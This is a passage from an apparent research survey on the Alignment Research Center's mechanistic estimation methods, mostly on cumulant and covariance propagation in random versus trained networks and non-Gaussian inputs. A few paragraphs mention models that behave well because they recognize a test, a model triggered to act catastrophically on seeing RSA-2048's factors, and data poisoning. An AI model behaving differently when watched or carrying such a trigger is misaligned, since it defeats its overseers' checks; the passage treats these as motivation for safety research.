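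The effective width determines how quickly the fourth cumulant shrinks. Its usual scale-free version is the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and about 2.4 for the ReLU of a standard Gaussian. An equally weighted sum of 256 such independent activations has an excess kurtosis of 2.4/256, or about 0.009. With the one dominant weight, it is about 0.6, and widening the layer doesn't bring it below that as long as that weight contributes half the variance.

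Large weights also create correlations between neurons, even when the weights are independent. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights*, study a layer whose weights are independent but heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a Gaussian. One of their examples is a sparse matrix, in which each neuron receives only a handful of inputs, however wide the layer is. Two neurons that share an input then have a sizeable term in common, which does not shrink with width, whereas with Gaussian weights it would shrink like 1/√n. They prove results about the spectrum of such layers for smooth and bounded activation functions, but do not test any estimator.

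It is less clear that trained networks have heavy-tailed weights in this sense. Most of the evidence concerns the spectrum of a weight matrix W, meaning the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A single huge entry always produces a large eigenvalue, but many ordinary-sized entries can produce one too. If every entry of a 256 × 256 matrix is +1/16, the matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 16. With random signs on the same entries, the largest stretch is only about 2. A heavy-tailed spectrum can therefore come from ordinary-sized weights that are correlated.

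The eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent Gaussian weights follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. At ARC's initialization, that edge is at 8. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) compared trained image networks with this baseline. In smaller and older networks, they found a threshold in eigenvalue size that separated signal from random-looking noise. In the best networks of the time, including AlexNet and Inception, the spectrum had a heavy tail and no such threshold.

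They described training as passing through several phases, which *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) lists in order. The spectrum starts out random-like, and then a few eigenvalues emerge above its edge. Later the edge dissolves and the tail approaches a power law. The matrix can then lose most of its rank in a further phase. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reviews this evidence and reports that the shift from Marchenko–Pastur to heavy tails occurs across different networks and datasets.

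The pattern extends to language models. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the final-layer spectra of ResNet50, an image classifier, and Pythia-12B, a language model. Their distribution allows for a case seen in practice, where the spectrum is heavy-tailed but the individual weights are not. *HTMuon* (2026), which proposes a training method based on these findings, notes that better-trained models tend to have heavier tails. If so, the networks people most want to analyse also differ most from ARC's random networks.

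*SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning built on the same observations, attributes the heavy tails to strong correlations between the weights, which reflect correlations in the training data. But it models each matrix as if its entries were independent and heavy-tailed, because that reproduces the spectrum. This substitution may be harmless in a theory of spectra, but it matters for an estimator, because a few dominant weights require different corrections than many coordinated ones.

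A heavy-tailed spectrum is also weak evidence that an estimator will fail. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) criticizes quality measures based on weights alone because they can change when the network's function does not. For example, multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 changes the network's spectra but not its outputs. Covariance propagation gives the same estimate after this rescaling, because the mean and standard deviation of a ReLU's output scale in proportion to its input, so the two changes cancel. The K = 1 algorithm's estimate does change, because it tracks only the average variance across the layer, which the enlarged neuron distorts.

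Large language models also have outlier activations, a few values in a layer that are many times larger than the rest. An outlier that is nearly the same on every input just shifts the mean, which cumulant propagation handles easily, but one that is large only on certain inputs can dominate the sums in the next layer, even if all the weights are ordinary in size. Wu and colleagues' experiments on random MLPs do not test either case.

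### Lazy training and feature learning

How far training moves a wide network from its random start depends on the initial scale of the weights and the learning rate in each layer. Theorists distinguish two regimes. In lazy training, the change in each neuron's incoming sum shrinks as the network gets wider, and the network learns through the combined effect of many tiny changes. In feature learning, the change does not shrink with width, so the neurons come to respond to different things than they did at the start.

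Individual weights change little in both feature learning and lazy training. At width 256, a hidden-layer weight starts with a size of about 0.09. It typically changes by about 1/256, or 4% of its initial size, in feature learning and by about 1/4,096 in lazy training. But each neuron sums 256 inputs, and gradient descent can match the signs of the weight changes to the signs of the activations. If the activations have a size of about 1, matched changes of 1/256 move the sum by about 1, while random changes of the same size would move it by only about 1/16. Matched changes in lazy training also move it by about 1/16.

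Lazy training leaves the hidden layers almost the same, but it must change the network's output substantially for the network to learn. The output combines 256 neurons with weights of about 1/16. Training shifts each neuron by about 1/16 in the direction that matches the sign of its output weight, so the shifts add up to a change of about 1 in the output. The estimator's small errors for each neuron could add up in the same way, making its estimate of the output inaccurate.

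This can be made more precise, because a lazy network's output is nearly linear in the changes to its weights. If θ₀ is the initial set of weights and Δθ is the change made by training, then

E[M(x)] after training ≈ E[M(x)] at θ₀ + (gradient of E[M(x)] at θ₀) · Δθ.

Wu and colleagues' theorem covers the first term on the right. To get the second term right, the estimate must also have the correct slope in the direction that training moved the weights. The theorem does not cover this, because it averages over random weights. A network of width 256 with four hidden layers has 327,680 weights, so a random direction typically overlaps with any particular one by only about one part in 570. The estimator could therefore have the wrong slope along one direction without this being noticeable on random networks. Whether training follows such a direction is an open question.

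Existing theories of lazy training mostly hold the input fixed and average over random initial weights, whereas ARC holds the weights fixed and averages over inputs. These theories therefore do not settle whether heuristic estimation results on random networks carry over to trained ones. Mike Winer, writing as Mikewins, says that people confuse the two kinds of averaging so often that he includes a slide on the difference in every talk he gives on the subject.

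Feature learning casts more doubt on the Gaussian approximation. Winer writes that trained deep networks lack the jointly Gaussian behaviour of random ones, and that ARC will have to deal with this at some point. He suggests wide MLPs trained in a feature-learning regime as one possible place to start. His claim is a judgement about trained networks in general, and no theorem gives the size of the estimator's error on them. Feature learning can also make a network simpler. If every neuron depends on the same single combination of the inputs, a one-dimensional integral gives the exact average output. The unchanged algorithm could fail on such a network even though an estimator designed for it would succeed easily.

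Cumulant propagation is exact for any network with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and no activation function on the output, whatever its weights are. Training therefore cannot reduce the method's accuracy on these networks in either regime.

This guarantee no longer holds if the output has an activation function, because the final sum may not be Gaussian. ARC's partly trained networks have an activation function there. ARC has doubts about using cumulant propagation on these networks with the worst possible second layer, but second layers from ordinary training may be easier to handle.

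Wu and colleagues' distillation experiment gives a little evidence about partly trained networks. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher, using gradient descent on covariance-propagation estimates of the loss. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used similar compute. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the student moved away from its random initialization. They also point out that a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors tend to average out across steps. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a network of width 8 is too narrow to test a theory of wide networks.

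The theory leaves open the case of trained networks, and Wu and colleagues also list random MLPs with non-independent or non-Gaussian weights as an unsolved problem. The Alignment Research Center designs its estimators to be right for most weights. If a trained network's true average were many standard deviations from the estimate, the center would treat this as a sign that the network has structure the center has not yet described.

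## Input distributions that are not Gaussian

ARC's results on random networks depend on the inputs as well as the weights. Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which have a known formula when the inputs are standard Gaussian. Photographs, news articles and chatbot questions have no such formula, and people know their distributions only through examples. ARC's post *Low probability estimation in language models* takes the input distribution as given and leaves open where it comes from. Wu and colleagues hope to apply analytic methods when the inputs have a formal description, as in board games or simulated physics. They list inputs available only through examples as a key open challenge.

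An estimator can benefit greatly from a known formula for the input distribution. ARC's public contest uses standard Gaussian inputs, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, by the pseudonymous contestant skibidi toilet (2026), takes advantage of this. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the average output is the average length of a Gaussian input times the average output over inputs of length 1. The average length has an exact formula, which leaves the estimator to deal only with the directions of the inputs, and Gaussian inputs cover these evenly. Photographs used as inputs have no known formula for their lengths and are spread unevenly across directions.

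### Non-Gaussian inputs and unknown inputs

The distribution of photographs is far from Gaussian, and nobody has written it down. These two difficulties can also occur separately. A string of fair coin flips is non-Gaussian, but its cumulants are known exactly. A Gaussian whose mean nobody has measured has only the second difficulty.

Non-Gaussian inputs add little error if they are independent and the first layer is random. An input that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has a fourth cumulant of −2. In an equally weighted sum of 256 such inputs, the excess kurtosis is −2/256, or about −0.008, so the sum is almost Gaussian.

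Dependent inputs are harder. For example, suppose a collection of artificial images varies in contrast: the pixels are independent Gaussians with variance 0.5 in half of the images and 1.5 in the other half. Over the whole collection, each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two pixels are correlated, as for a standard Gaussian. But all the pixels in an image share its contrast, so every weighted sum of pixels has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, however many pixels there are. The dependence first appears at fourth order, where the squares of any two pixels have a covariance of 0.25.

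Covariance propagation gives the same estimate for these images as for standard Gaussian inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, the output scales with the contrast, and the true average output is 0.966 times the average for standard Gaussian inputs. Even if the rest of the calculation were perfect, the estimate would be 3.5% too high, and a wider network would not reduce the error.

When an input distribution has no known formula, its cumulants have to be measured from data. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) did this for 64 × 64 colour images in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. Each image is a list of 12,288 numbers, so the covariance matrix for one class has about 150 million entries, and a third-order table would have 1.9 trillion. They had 20,000 images per class. Each entry in the covariance matrix may be fairly accurate, but the errors add up. If the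 true variance were 1 in every direction, the variances measured from 20,000 images would range from about 0.05 to 3.2, depending on the direction. Belrose and colleagues used a standard correction that pulls such extremes toward the average.

Cumulants can also be computed for text. Belrose and colleagues encode each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token it is. They prove that the moments of this encoding, which determine its cumulants, are the frequencies of token combinations. The second-order moments, for example, include how often one token directly follows another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of these frequencies for one pair of neighbouring positions has 2.5 billion entries.

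Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) point out in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that a distribution with any nonzero cumulant above order two has infinitely many nonzero cumulants. So if we measure cumulants up to third order, find a nonzero one at third order, and set the rest to zero, no real distribution matches the resulting list. An estimator can still use the truncated list as an approximation, but we cannot check its estimates by sampling from a distribution with those cumulants.

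### Ways to supply a distribution

Researchers have proposed several ways to give the estimator an input distribution it can use. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center suggests treating a generative model as the first layers of the network. To study a classifier of animal pictures, one would attach it to a model that turns random noise into animal pictures. The combined network takes random noise as input, so the original method applies in principle.

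Attaching a generator to the classifier makes the network harder to analyse, because the generator is also trained and adds depth. If depth raised the error as Wu and colleagues conjecture for random networks, attaching a 12-layer generator to a 4-layer classifier would multiply the error by 16 for K = 2 and by 64 for K = 3. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, also applies the same network many times while removing noise from an image, and a language model runs once per token. ARC expects such reuse of weights to make estimation much harder, even when the weights are random. Finally, the estimate covers only the images the generator produces, so it leaves out any rare kind of real image that the generator never produces.

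David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that a generator helps much. In the discussion of his post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that using one only moves the problem, because the generator was itself trained on real data and ARC would have to explain its behaviour on that data. He also worries about spending effort on explaining why the generator behaves as it does, which the model under study never needed to learn. A commenter replied that if explaining a network takes little more work than training it, explaining the generator is feasible too. Matolcsi accepted that the extra work was not a separate objection, but the need to explain a network trained on real data remained.

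A less demanding option is to choose a family of distributions with a few unknown parameters, fit the parameters to examples, and propagate the fitted distribution through the network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the Alignment Research Center, Mike Winer suggests families ranging from a Gaussian with an unknown mean to the outputs of a diffusion model with random weights. However, the true distribution may not belong to the chosen family.

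One can also split the data by class, fit the cumulants of each class, propagate each set separately and average the results. Fischer and colleagues used such class-conditional cumulants to train small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Splitting the artificial images by contrast would solve the problem completely, since each half is exactly Gaussian. But ten classes require ten propagations, and each class has fewer examples from which to estimate its cumulants. The labels must also capture the variation that makes the data non-Gaussian, and photographs labelled "dog", for example, still vary in contrast.

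### Estimating a tail from 100 draws

A small example shows how fitting can help. Suppose a quantity is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but the estimator is given only the variance. It has to estimate, from T = 100 draws, the probability that the quantity exceeds 4. The true probability is about 3.2 in 100,000.

Counting how many of the T = 100 draws exceed 4 gives a nearly useless estimate of the true probability p. About 99.7% of the time, no draw exceeds 4 and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1 in 100, which is over 300 times too high. Its standard error is √(p/T) = 0.00056, about 18 times p.

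The alternative is to average the draws and compute the tail of a Gaussian with that mean. The average has a standard error of 1/√T = 0.1. Near the true mean, the tail probability changes by about 0.00013 per unit change in the mean, so an error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.000013, or 0.4 times the true probability. Counting would need about 180,000 draws to be this accurate. The squared error of both methods falls in proportion to 1/T, as Winer notes for this kind of problem, but fitting the mean gives a much smaller error for the same number of draws.

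All of this gain depends on the Gaussian assumption. In the contrast example, half the draws have variance 0.5 and half have variance 1.5, but the mean is still 0 and the overall variance is still 1. The probability of exceeding 4 is now about 27 in 100,000, but the fitted estimate still approaches 3.2 in 100,000 as T grows, which is too low by a factor of 8.6. With 100 draws, the fitted estimate still has a smaller typical error than counting, but beyond about 4,700 draws counting is more accurate.

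Here, 1,000 draws would be enough to reveal the excess kurtosis and suggest a better family. Rarer departures are harder to notice. If one draw in 10,000 were exactly 5 and the rest were standard Gaussian, the true probability would be four times the fitted one, but a sample of 1,000 draws would usually not include a 5.

### Which input statistics networks use

One can measure how much a Gaussian fit distorts a real network's average output by running the network on both real inputs and samples from the fitted Gaussian, then comparing the averages. The difference is the error that would remain even if the estimator propagated the Gaussian perfectly. Researchers have made such comparisons to study how networks learn.

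In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a diffusion model on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, the model's average loss was the same on real photographs as on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the photographs because it had begun to use higher-order statistics. A Gaussian fit would therefore give the right average loss only early in training, and even then it might give the wrong probability for a rare event.

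For image classifiers, the error can become very large. Belrose and colleagues tested networks throughout training on artificial images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class. Accuracy on these images rose early in training and then fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing. Estimates based on the same Gaussians would therefore suggest that the trained network had learned almost nothing. The decline was small for the simple datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images of digits and clothes. An estimator's success on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that it would work on photographs.

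Refinetti and colleagues proposed that networks first use means and covariances and later use higher-order statistics, a rule now called the distributional simplicity bias. They trained copies of one image classifier on increasingly realistic imitations of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real photographs. The copy trained on Gaussian imitations performed as well as one trained on the photographs themselves for about 50 steps. Copies trained on the output of two image generators did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The order was the same in a network already trained on another image task, so it does not require random initial weights.

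Their results also suggest that networks use only part of the higher-order information. The two generators probably differ in their third- and fourth-order cumulants, yet the copies trained on their images performed alike long after the Gaussian copy had begun to do worse. If networks do use only part of this information, an estimator might need only a small part of those enormous tables, but it would still have to identify which part.

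The theory helps explain the order. Bardone and colleagues prove that a very simple diffusion model can learn a pairwise pattern in d-dimensional data from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, whereas a pattern visible only in the fourth cumulant takes at least about d³. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, d is 1,024 and d³ is about a billion. But if the two patterns are related, the model can also learn the fourth-order one from a number of examples proportional to d. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) found that methods that leave the first layer random need far more data than trained networks to pick up higher-order patterns. Treating inputs as Gaussian may therefore be fairly safe at initialization and become less safe as training adapts the first layer to their non-Gaussian structure.

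Language models show a similar progression. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on artificial text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. Their loss on this text reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again as the models learned to use the pattern within each passage. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with five training runs of a small GPT-2 model, whose predictions came to match the frequencies of longer and longer token sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes learning in this order.

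*Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction* (2025) finds that the cumulants of a language model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, grow during training and then level off. Part of this growth may only reflect larger logits, since doubling every logit multiplies the fourth cumulant by 16.

The progression may be a property of the data rather than of networks. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may learn common patterns first, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be of low order. If so, networks might not follow the progression on data with frequent high-order patterns. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial languages learned broad categories of words first and the narrower categories within them later, instead of building the broad ones from the narrow ones.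 The order of a statistic is therefore an imperfect guide to when a network will learn it.

### Trusting samples of the data but not of the model

Fitting a distribution to examples assumes that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. ARC forbids this kind of assumption about the model, but Winer defends it for inputs. No analysis of the weights can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. Winer argues that this is safe because gradient descent has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the parameters of nature that way.

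This argument answers the worry about deception well. A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, but natural processes such as the weather do not change because someone is recording them. But the argument does not show that samples of natural data are enough. In the example where one draw in 10,000 is 5, the estimate is wrong without any deception. We also cannot tell from documents collected today how often a model will read genuine news from 2032. A mechanistic estimate may still handle unseen combinations of familiar features, but only if the fitted distribution gives those combinations roughly the right probability.

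The choice of samples also matters, because training adapts the weights to chance features of the training set. In the example with 20,000 images, a network might come to depend on a direction whose measured variance is 0.05 although its true variance is 1. An estimate fitted to the same images would have the same error, which could be detected using fresh images.

Matolcsi raises the harder problem of deciding what counts as a fact about the data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people write that, and nothing inside the model can explain why they do. ARC has to accept such facts without explanation. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as such a fact, the method gives no protection against deception.

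An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the center now accepts unexplained facts only about data from an unknown distribution, and prefers the simplest facts that suffice. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas a claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. Anything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent, should have an explanation. This boundary is clearer than what ARC had before, but the researcher says it is not the center's main focus and that ARC can't test it until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

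### Inputs chosen by an adversary or by other models

Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data. Users who try to provoke harmful answers raise a similar problem, because they choose their inputs after studying the model. Once someone publishes a successful attack, an input that was too rare to appear in any sample may become common.

ARC's training proposal uses an adversary that searches for harmful input distributions. The developers run this search, so they can write down the distribution it finds, but they may be unable to sample from it. ARC's example is a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. Training should remove this behaviour even if the developers cannot factor the number and so cannot show the model its factors.

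An adversary also makes the inputs depend on the weights, whereas ARC's theorem fixes the input distribution before averaging over random weights. Suppose a neuron adds up 256 standard Gaussian inputs, with weights whose squares sum to 1, and fires when the total exceeds 4. Its chance of firing is 3.2 in 100,000. Shifting the mean of the inputs by a distance of 3 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.19, which roughly doubles or halves that chance. An adversary who shifts the mean by the same distance along the neuron's weight vector moves the total by 3 and raises the chance to 16%. Cumulant propagation handles this single neuron exactly, because it is given the new mean. In deeper layers, there is no guarantee that the cumulants it discards stay small when the adversary chooses the inputs based on the weights.

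Inputs from other AI models weaken Winer's argument further, because gradient descent has optimized those models' parameters too. An assistant may read web pages written by one model and messages from another, and in a long conversation it also reads its own earlier replies. If developers have the weights of the other models, they can include them in the network they analyze, with the same drawbacks as adding a generator. If they have only samples of the other models' text, they must assume that those models will behave much as they have in the past.

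## Automatic estimators tried on trained networks

Training breaks the assumptions behind ARC's theorem, but we can't infer from that how large the estimator's errors become. A few researchers have measured them, mostly for other purposes, such as studying how input noise affects a network's predictions. They ran covariance propagation, or something close to it, without advice or adapting it to each network, so their results bear on the unchanged-algorithm claim. The networks are all small. The researchers usually checked their estimates against a very large sample, which shows how accurate the estimates are but not whether sampling would have been more accurate with the same compute.

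### Accuracy before and after training

*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) ran the same estimator on 50 random networks and 50 trained ones. Each input is a pair of numbers from one of four round Gaussian clusters, centred at (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The network should output +1 for the first two clusters and −1 for the other two. The clusters overlap slightly, so the best possible accuracy is 97.5%, and the trained networks averaged 97.0%. Since each cluster is exactly Gaussian, the researchers could propagate the mean and covariance of one cluster at a time, then combine the four predicted output distributions.

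They compared the prediction with the outputs on test data using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The divergence was small for both groups and grew slightly with depth. It was larger for the trained networks, by an amount Fischer and colleagues call modest.

This is encouraging, but it is not quite the measurement ARC needs. The divergence compares whole distributions, and the prediction for each cluster is always Gaussian. In a network with one hidden layer, the estimated mean is exact for any weights, but the divergence is still above zero because the real outputs aren't Gaussian. The test set of 10,000 inputs is also too small to detect an error in the mean much smaller than a hundredth of the output's standard deviation. Fischer and colleagues did not compare the estimator with sampling at equal compute.

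They also worked out conditions under which a wide trained layer stays nearly Gaussian. The weights must keep a typical size of 1/√n, the neurons must be only weakly correlated, and the next layer's weight vectors must produce nearly uncorrelated combinations of activations. Cumulants above second order are then at most about 1/√n. These conditions allow the weights to move further from their starting values than in lazy training. They are sufficient but not necessary, since two perfectly correlated neurons can still be jointly Gaussian. One could check the conditions in a trained network before relying on covariance propagation.

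A test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits gave even better results. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived the series for the covariance of two neurons. ARC's algorithm keeps only the first term of this series. They tried their method first on random networks, then on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. (A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image.) In each of 200 trials on the trained network, the input was one test image plus Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix. They estimated the mean and variance of each of the ten class scores and compared these estimates with the values from 75,000 samples.

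| Network | Sampled mean ÷ estimate | Sampled variance ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected, 4 layers | 1.000 ± 0.014 | 1.010 ± 0.011 |
| Random, fully connected, 8 layers | 1.000 ± 0.001 | 1.016 ± 0.017 |
| Random, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.001 ± 0.021 | 1.007 ± 0.006 |
| Random, convolutional, 8 layers | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.009 ± 0.007 |
| Trained on MNIST, range over ten scores | 0.999 to 1.001, ± at most 0.015 | 1.001 to 1.009, ± at most 0.009 |

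The estimates for the trained network are about as good as those for the random ones. Wright and colleagues also tested an older method that replaces parts of the network with linear approximations. The true variances were 38% to 73% larger than its estimates on the trained network, compared with 7% to 22% on the random ones. The trained network must therefore have been far from linear over the range of the noise. The problem would have been easy if the noise had been weak enough for the network to behave like a linear function.

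The ratios for the mean are harder to interpret, because they give the error relative to the mean rather than to the output's standard deviation. Suppose a class score has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An error of 0.1% in the mean is then 0.01, or a fiftieth of the standard deviation, and sampling would need 2,500 inputs to match it. With a standard deviation of 5, sampling would need 250,000. The test also covers noise around one image at a time, which is a much simpler distribution than all images of digits.

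Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, found a clearer loss of accuracy from training. Their method, moment matching, is covariance propagation with exact formulas for the covariance of each Gaussian pair instead of a truncated series. They report results for 36 "random networks", but 16 of these had been trained by gradient descent to memorize ten random input–output pairs each. They report that moment matching is tens to thousands of times more accurate than common alternatives, but this figure pools the trained and untrained networks, so it can't be used for either group alone.

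The results for individual networks are more useful. The table below covers networks with three inputs, five hidden layers of width 400, one output and an S-shaped activation function. The last column, calculated from Kuang and Lin's figures, gives the number of random samples needed to estimate the mean with the same typical error as moment matching.

| Network | Variance of each input | True output variance | Moment matching | Moment matching without covariances | Samples with an equal error in the mean |
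|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0177 | 0.0255 | 190 |
| Untrained | 100 | 0.0337 | 0.0325 | 0.0461 | 230 |
| Trained | 1 | 2.39 | 1.65 | 0.040 | 220,000 |
| Trained | 100 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 0.062 | 370 |

Before training, the estimated variance is 9% too low in one case and 4% too low in the other. After training, it is about 30% too low in both. The KL divergence between Gaussians with the true and estimated moments is 6 times larger after training in the first case and 11 times larger in the second.

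The fifth column shows why. An estimator that ignores covariances between neurons overestimates the untrained network's output variance by about a third, but underestimates the trained network's by a factor of 59 in one case and 22 in the other. Nearly all of the trained network's output variance therefore comes from correlations between neurons that line up with the weights, even though the network learned only ten random points. Moment matching tracks these correlations, so it recovers most of the variance, but it misses the contribution of higher cumulants.

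The error in the mean, by contrast, is no worse for the trained network than for the untrained one, and in one case it is far better. Each row describes a single network, so the figure of 220,000 may be partly luck.

Training also changed which method did best. The unscented transform runs the network on a few chosen inputs, at most seven when the input has three numbers, and takes a weighted average of the results. At all three noise levels that Kuang and Lin tried, moment matching gave a smaller KL divergence than the older version of this transform on the untrained network, but a larger one on the trained network.

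An earlier version of the paper also tested a network trained on real data, which predicts California house prices from noisy inputs. Intervals meant to contain the true price 95% of the time did so 96.0% of the time with moment matching, and 49.7% of the time when the calculation ignored the noise. This shows that the estimates are useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of their accuracy, because the coverage also depends on how well the network predicts prices.

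### What the same compute would buy in samples

None of these comparisons gave sampling the same amount of compute as the estimator, but operation counts allow a rough comparison. Wu and colleagues count about 7n³ operations per layer for covariance propagation and about 2n² for running one sample, where n is the width. The estimator therefore uses as much compute as roughly 3.5n samples, or about 350 samples at width 100.

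On Wright and colleagues' random, fully connected networks of width 100, the estimator does well by this standard. Its estimate of the variance has an error of 1% to 2%, whereas an estimate from a sample of about 300 inputs would typically be off by 8%.

Their trained network is a less favourable case for the estimator, because sampling takes little compute in a convolutional network. Carrying a covariance matrix through a convolution takes about as much compute as applying that convolution twice for every activation in the layer. A layer with 28 × 28 positions and ten channels, for example, has 7,840 activations, so the estimator would use about as much compute as 16,000 samples. That many samples would give the variance to within about 1.1%, which is close to the estimator's own accuracy, so the two methods would perform about equally well in a network of that size. The reference sample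 of 75,000 has an error of about 0.5% in the variance, so it could not reveal a large advantage for the estimator.

Kuang and Lin measured running times, but for networks with a different activation function. On a network with five layers of width 400, moment matching took 88 milliseconds. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, took 1.79 seconds for 65,536 inputs, so it could have run about 3,200 inputs in 88 milliseconds. If the times are similar for the networks in the table, sampling would have estimated the mean more accurately than moment matching in the same time in three of the four rows, including both untrained ones.

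This does not contradict ARC's result, because Kuang and Lin's networks have only three inputs. However wide the first layer is, its neurons all depend on the same three numbers, and the incoming sums of two neurons have a typical correlation of about 0.58. So a sum of 400 such activations need not be close to Gaussian. In ARC's networks the input is as wide as the hidden layers, and at width 256 the typical correlation is about 0.06. Fischer and colleagues' clusters, with two inputs, have the same problem as Kuang and Lin's networks. Both studies show how the error changes with training but are a poor guide to its size in ARC's setting.

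A more informative test would start from ARC's own networks. One could train MLPs of width 256 on Gaussian inputs from many random seeds and, at several points during training, plot the mean squared errors of the estimator and of sampling at equal compute. The point where the curves cross would show how much training it takes before the unchanged algorithm becomes less accurate than sampling on that task.

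### Training a network on the estimate

An estimator that starts from the weights can also be used for training, because one can calculate how the estimate changes when a weight changes. Gradient descent then lowers the estimated loss instead of the loss on a batch of examples. This tests the estimator on every network along the training path. The test is demanding in one way, because gradient descent moves towards weights with a low estimated loss, including weights whose loss is underestimated.

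However, a network can also learn to compensate for a bad estimator. Kuang and Lin give a simple example. Multiplying a standard Gaussian by a gives a variable with variance a². Suppose a model is trained to choose a so that the variance is 9, but the variance is estimated with the faulty formula 2a. The model will learn a = 4.5, for which the formula gives exactly 9 but the true variance is 20.25. Checking the trained model with the same formula would not reveal the error.

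They avoided this problem in tests on Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. They trained the networks by sampling and only afterwards compared several estimators with a large sample. Moment matching came closest, with a KL divergence about a tenth that of Wright and colleagues' series. These networks have a single hidden layer, and the average is over weights for a fixed input, so the result bears only indirectly on ARC's problem.

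Wright and colleagues used their own estimator to train Bayesian networks on nine small datasets. On six datasets, these networks predicted test data better than networks trained on ten random samples at a time. They did worse on two and equally well on one. Wright and colleagues did not match the compute used by the two methods.

Fischer and colleagues trained ordinary networks to lower an estimated loss, which they computed by propagating each class's mean and covariance through the network. They then ran the trained networks on real images, so errors in the estimator would show up in the test accuracy. On MNIST, networks of width 100 trained in the usual way reached about 94% accuracy or more. Training on the estimate instead lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

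Fischer and colleagues also trained a third set of networks in the usual way, but on artificial images drawn from the Gaussian fitted to each class. These networks did 2.4 points worse than networks trained on real images. The remaining 0.9 points of the drop in performance came from using the estimator in place of sampling, so treating the digits as Gaussian did more harm than treating the hidden layers as Gaussian.

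On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, training on the estimate reached 37.6% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues suggest that training on the estimate did better because the estimator used class statistics from all 50,000 training images, while ordinary training used 100 images at a time. Both accuracies are far below those of good image classifiers, which use higher-order statistics that this estimator discards.

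They also built an artificial task in which the two classes had the same mean and covariance and differed only in cumulants of third order and higher. Networks trained on second-order estimates did no better than guessing. When they included higher-order input cumulants in the first layer only, the networks did nearly as well as ordinarily trained ones. The unchanged algorithm was therefore accurate enough to train these small networks, provided the first layer received the right input statistics. Fischer and colleagues did not compare the compute either.

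### Mechanistic distillation

Wu and colleagues did match the compute in their "mechanistic distillation" experiment, which used a student network and a random teacher. The teacher had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden layers of width 16. The student was the same except that its hidden layers had width 8.

The loss was the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over Gaussian inputs. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues stacked the networks side by side into one of width 24, gave both halves the same input, and ran covariance propagation on the whole. If A is an output of the teacher and B the matching output of the student, the loss is

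E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var[A] + Var[B] − 2 · Cov[A, B],

and covariance propagation supplies every term on the right.

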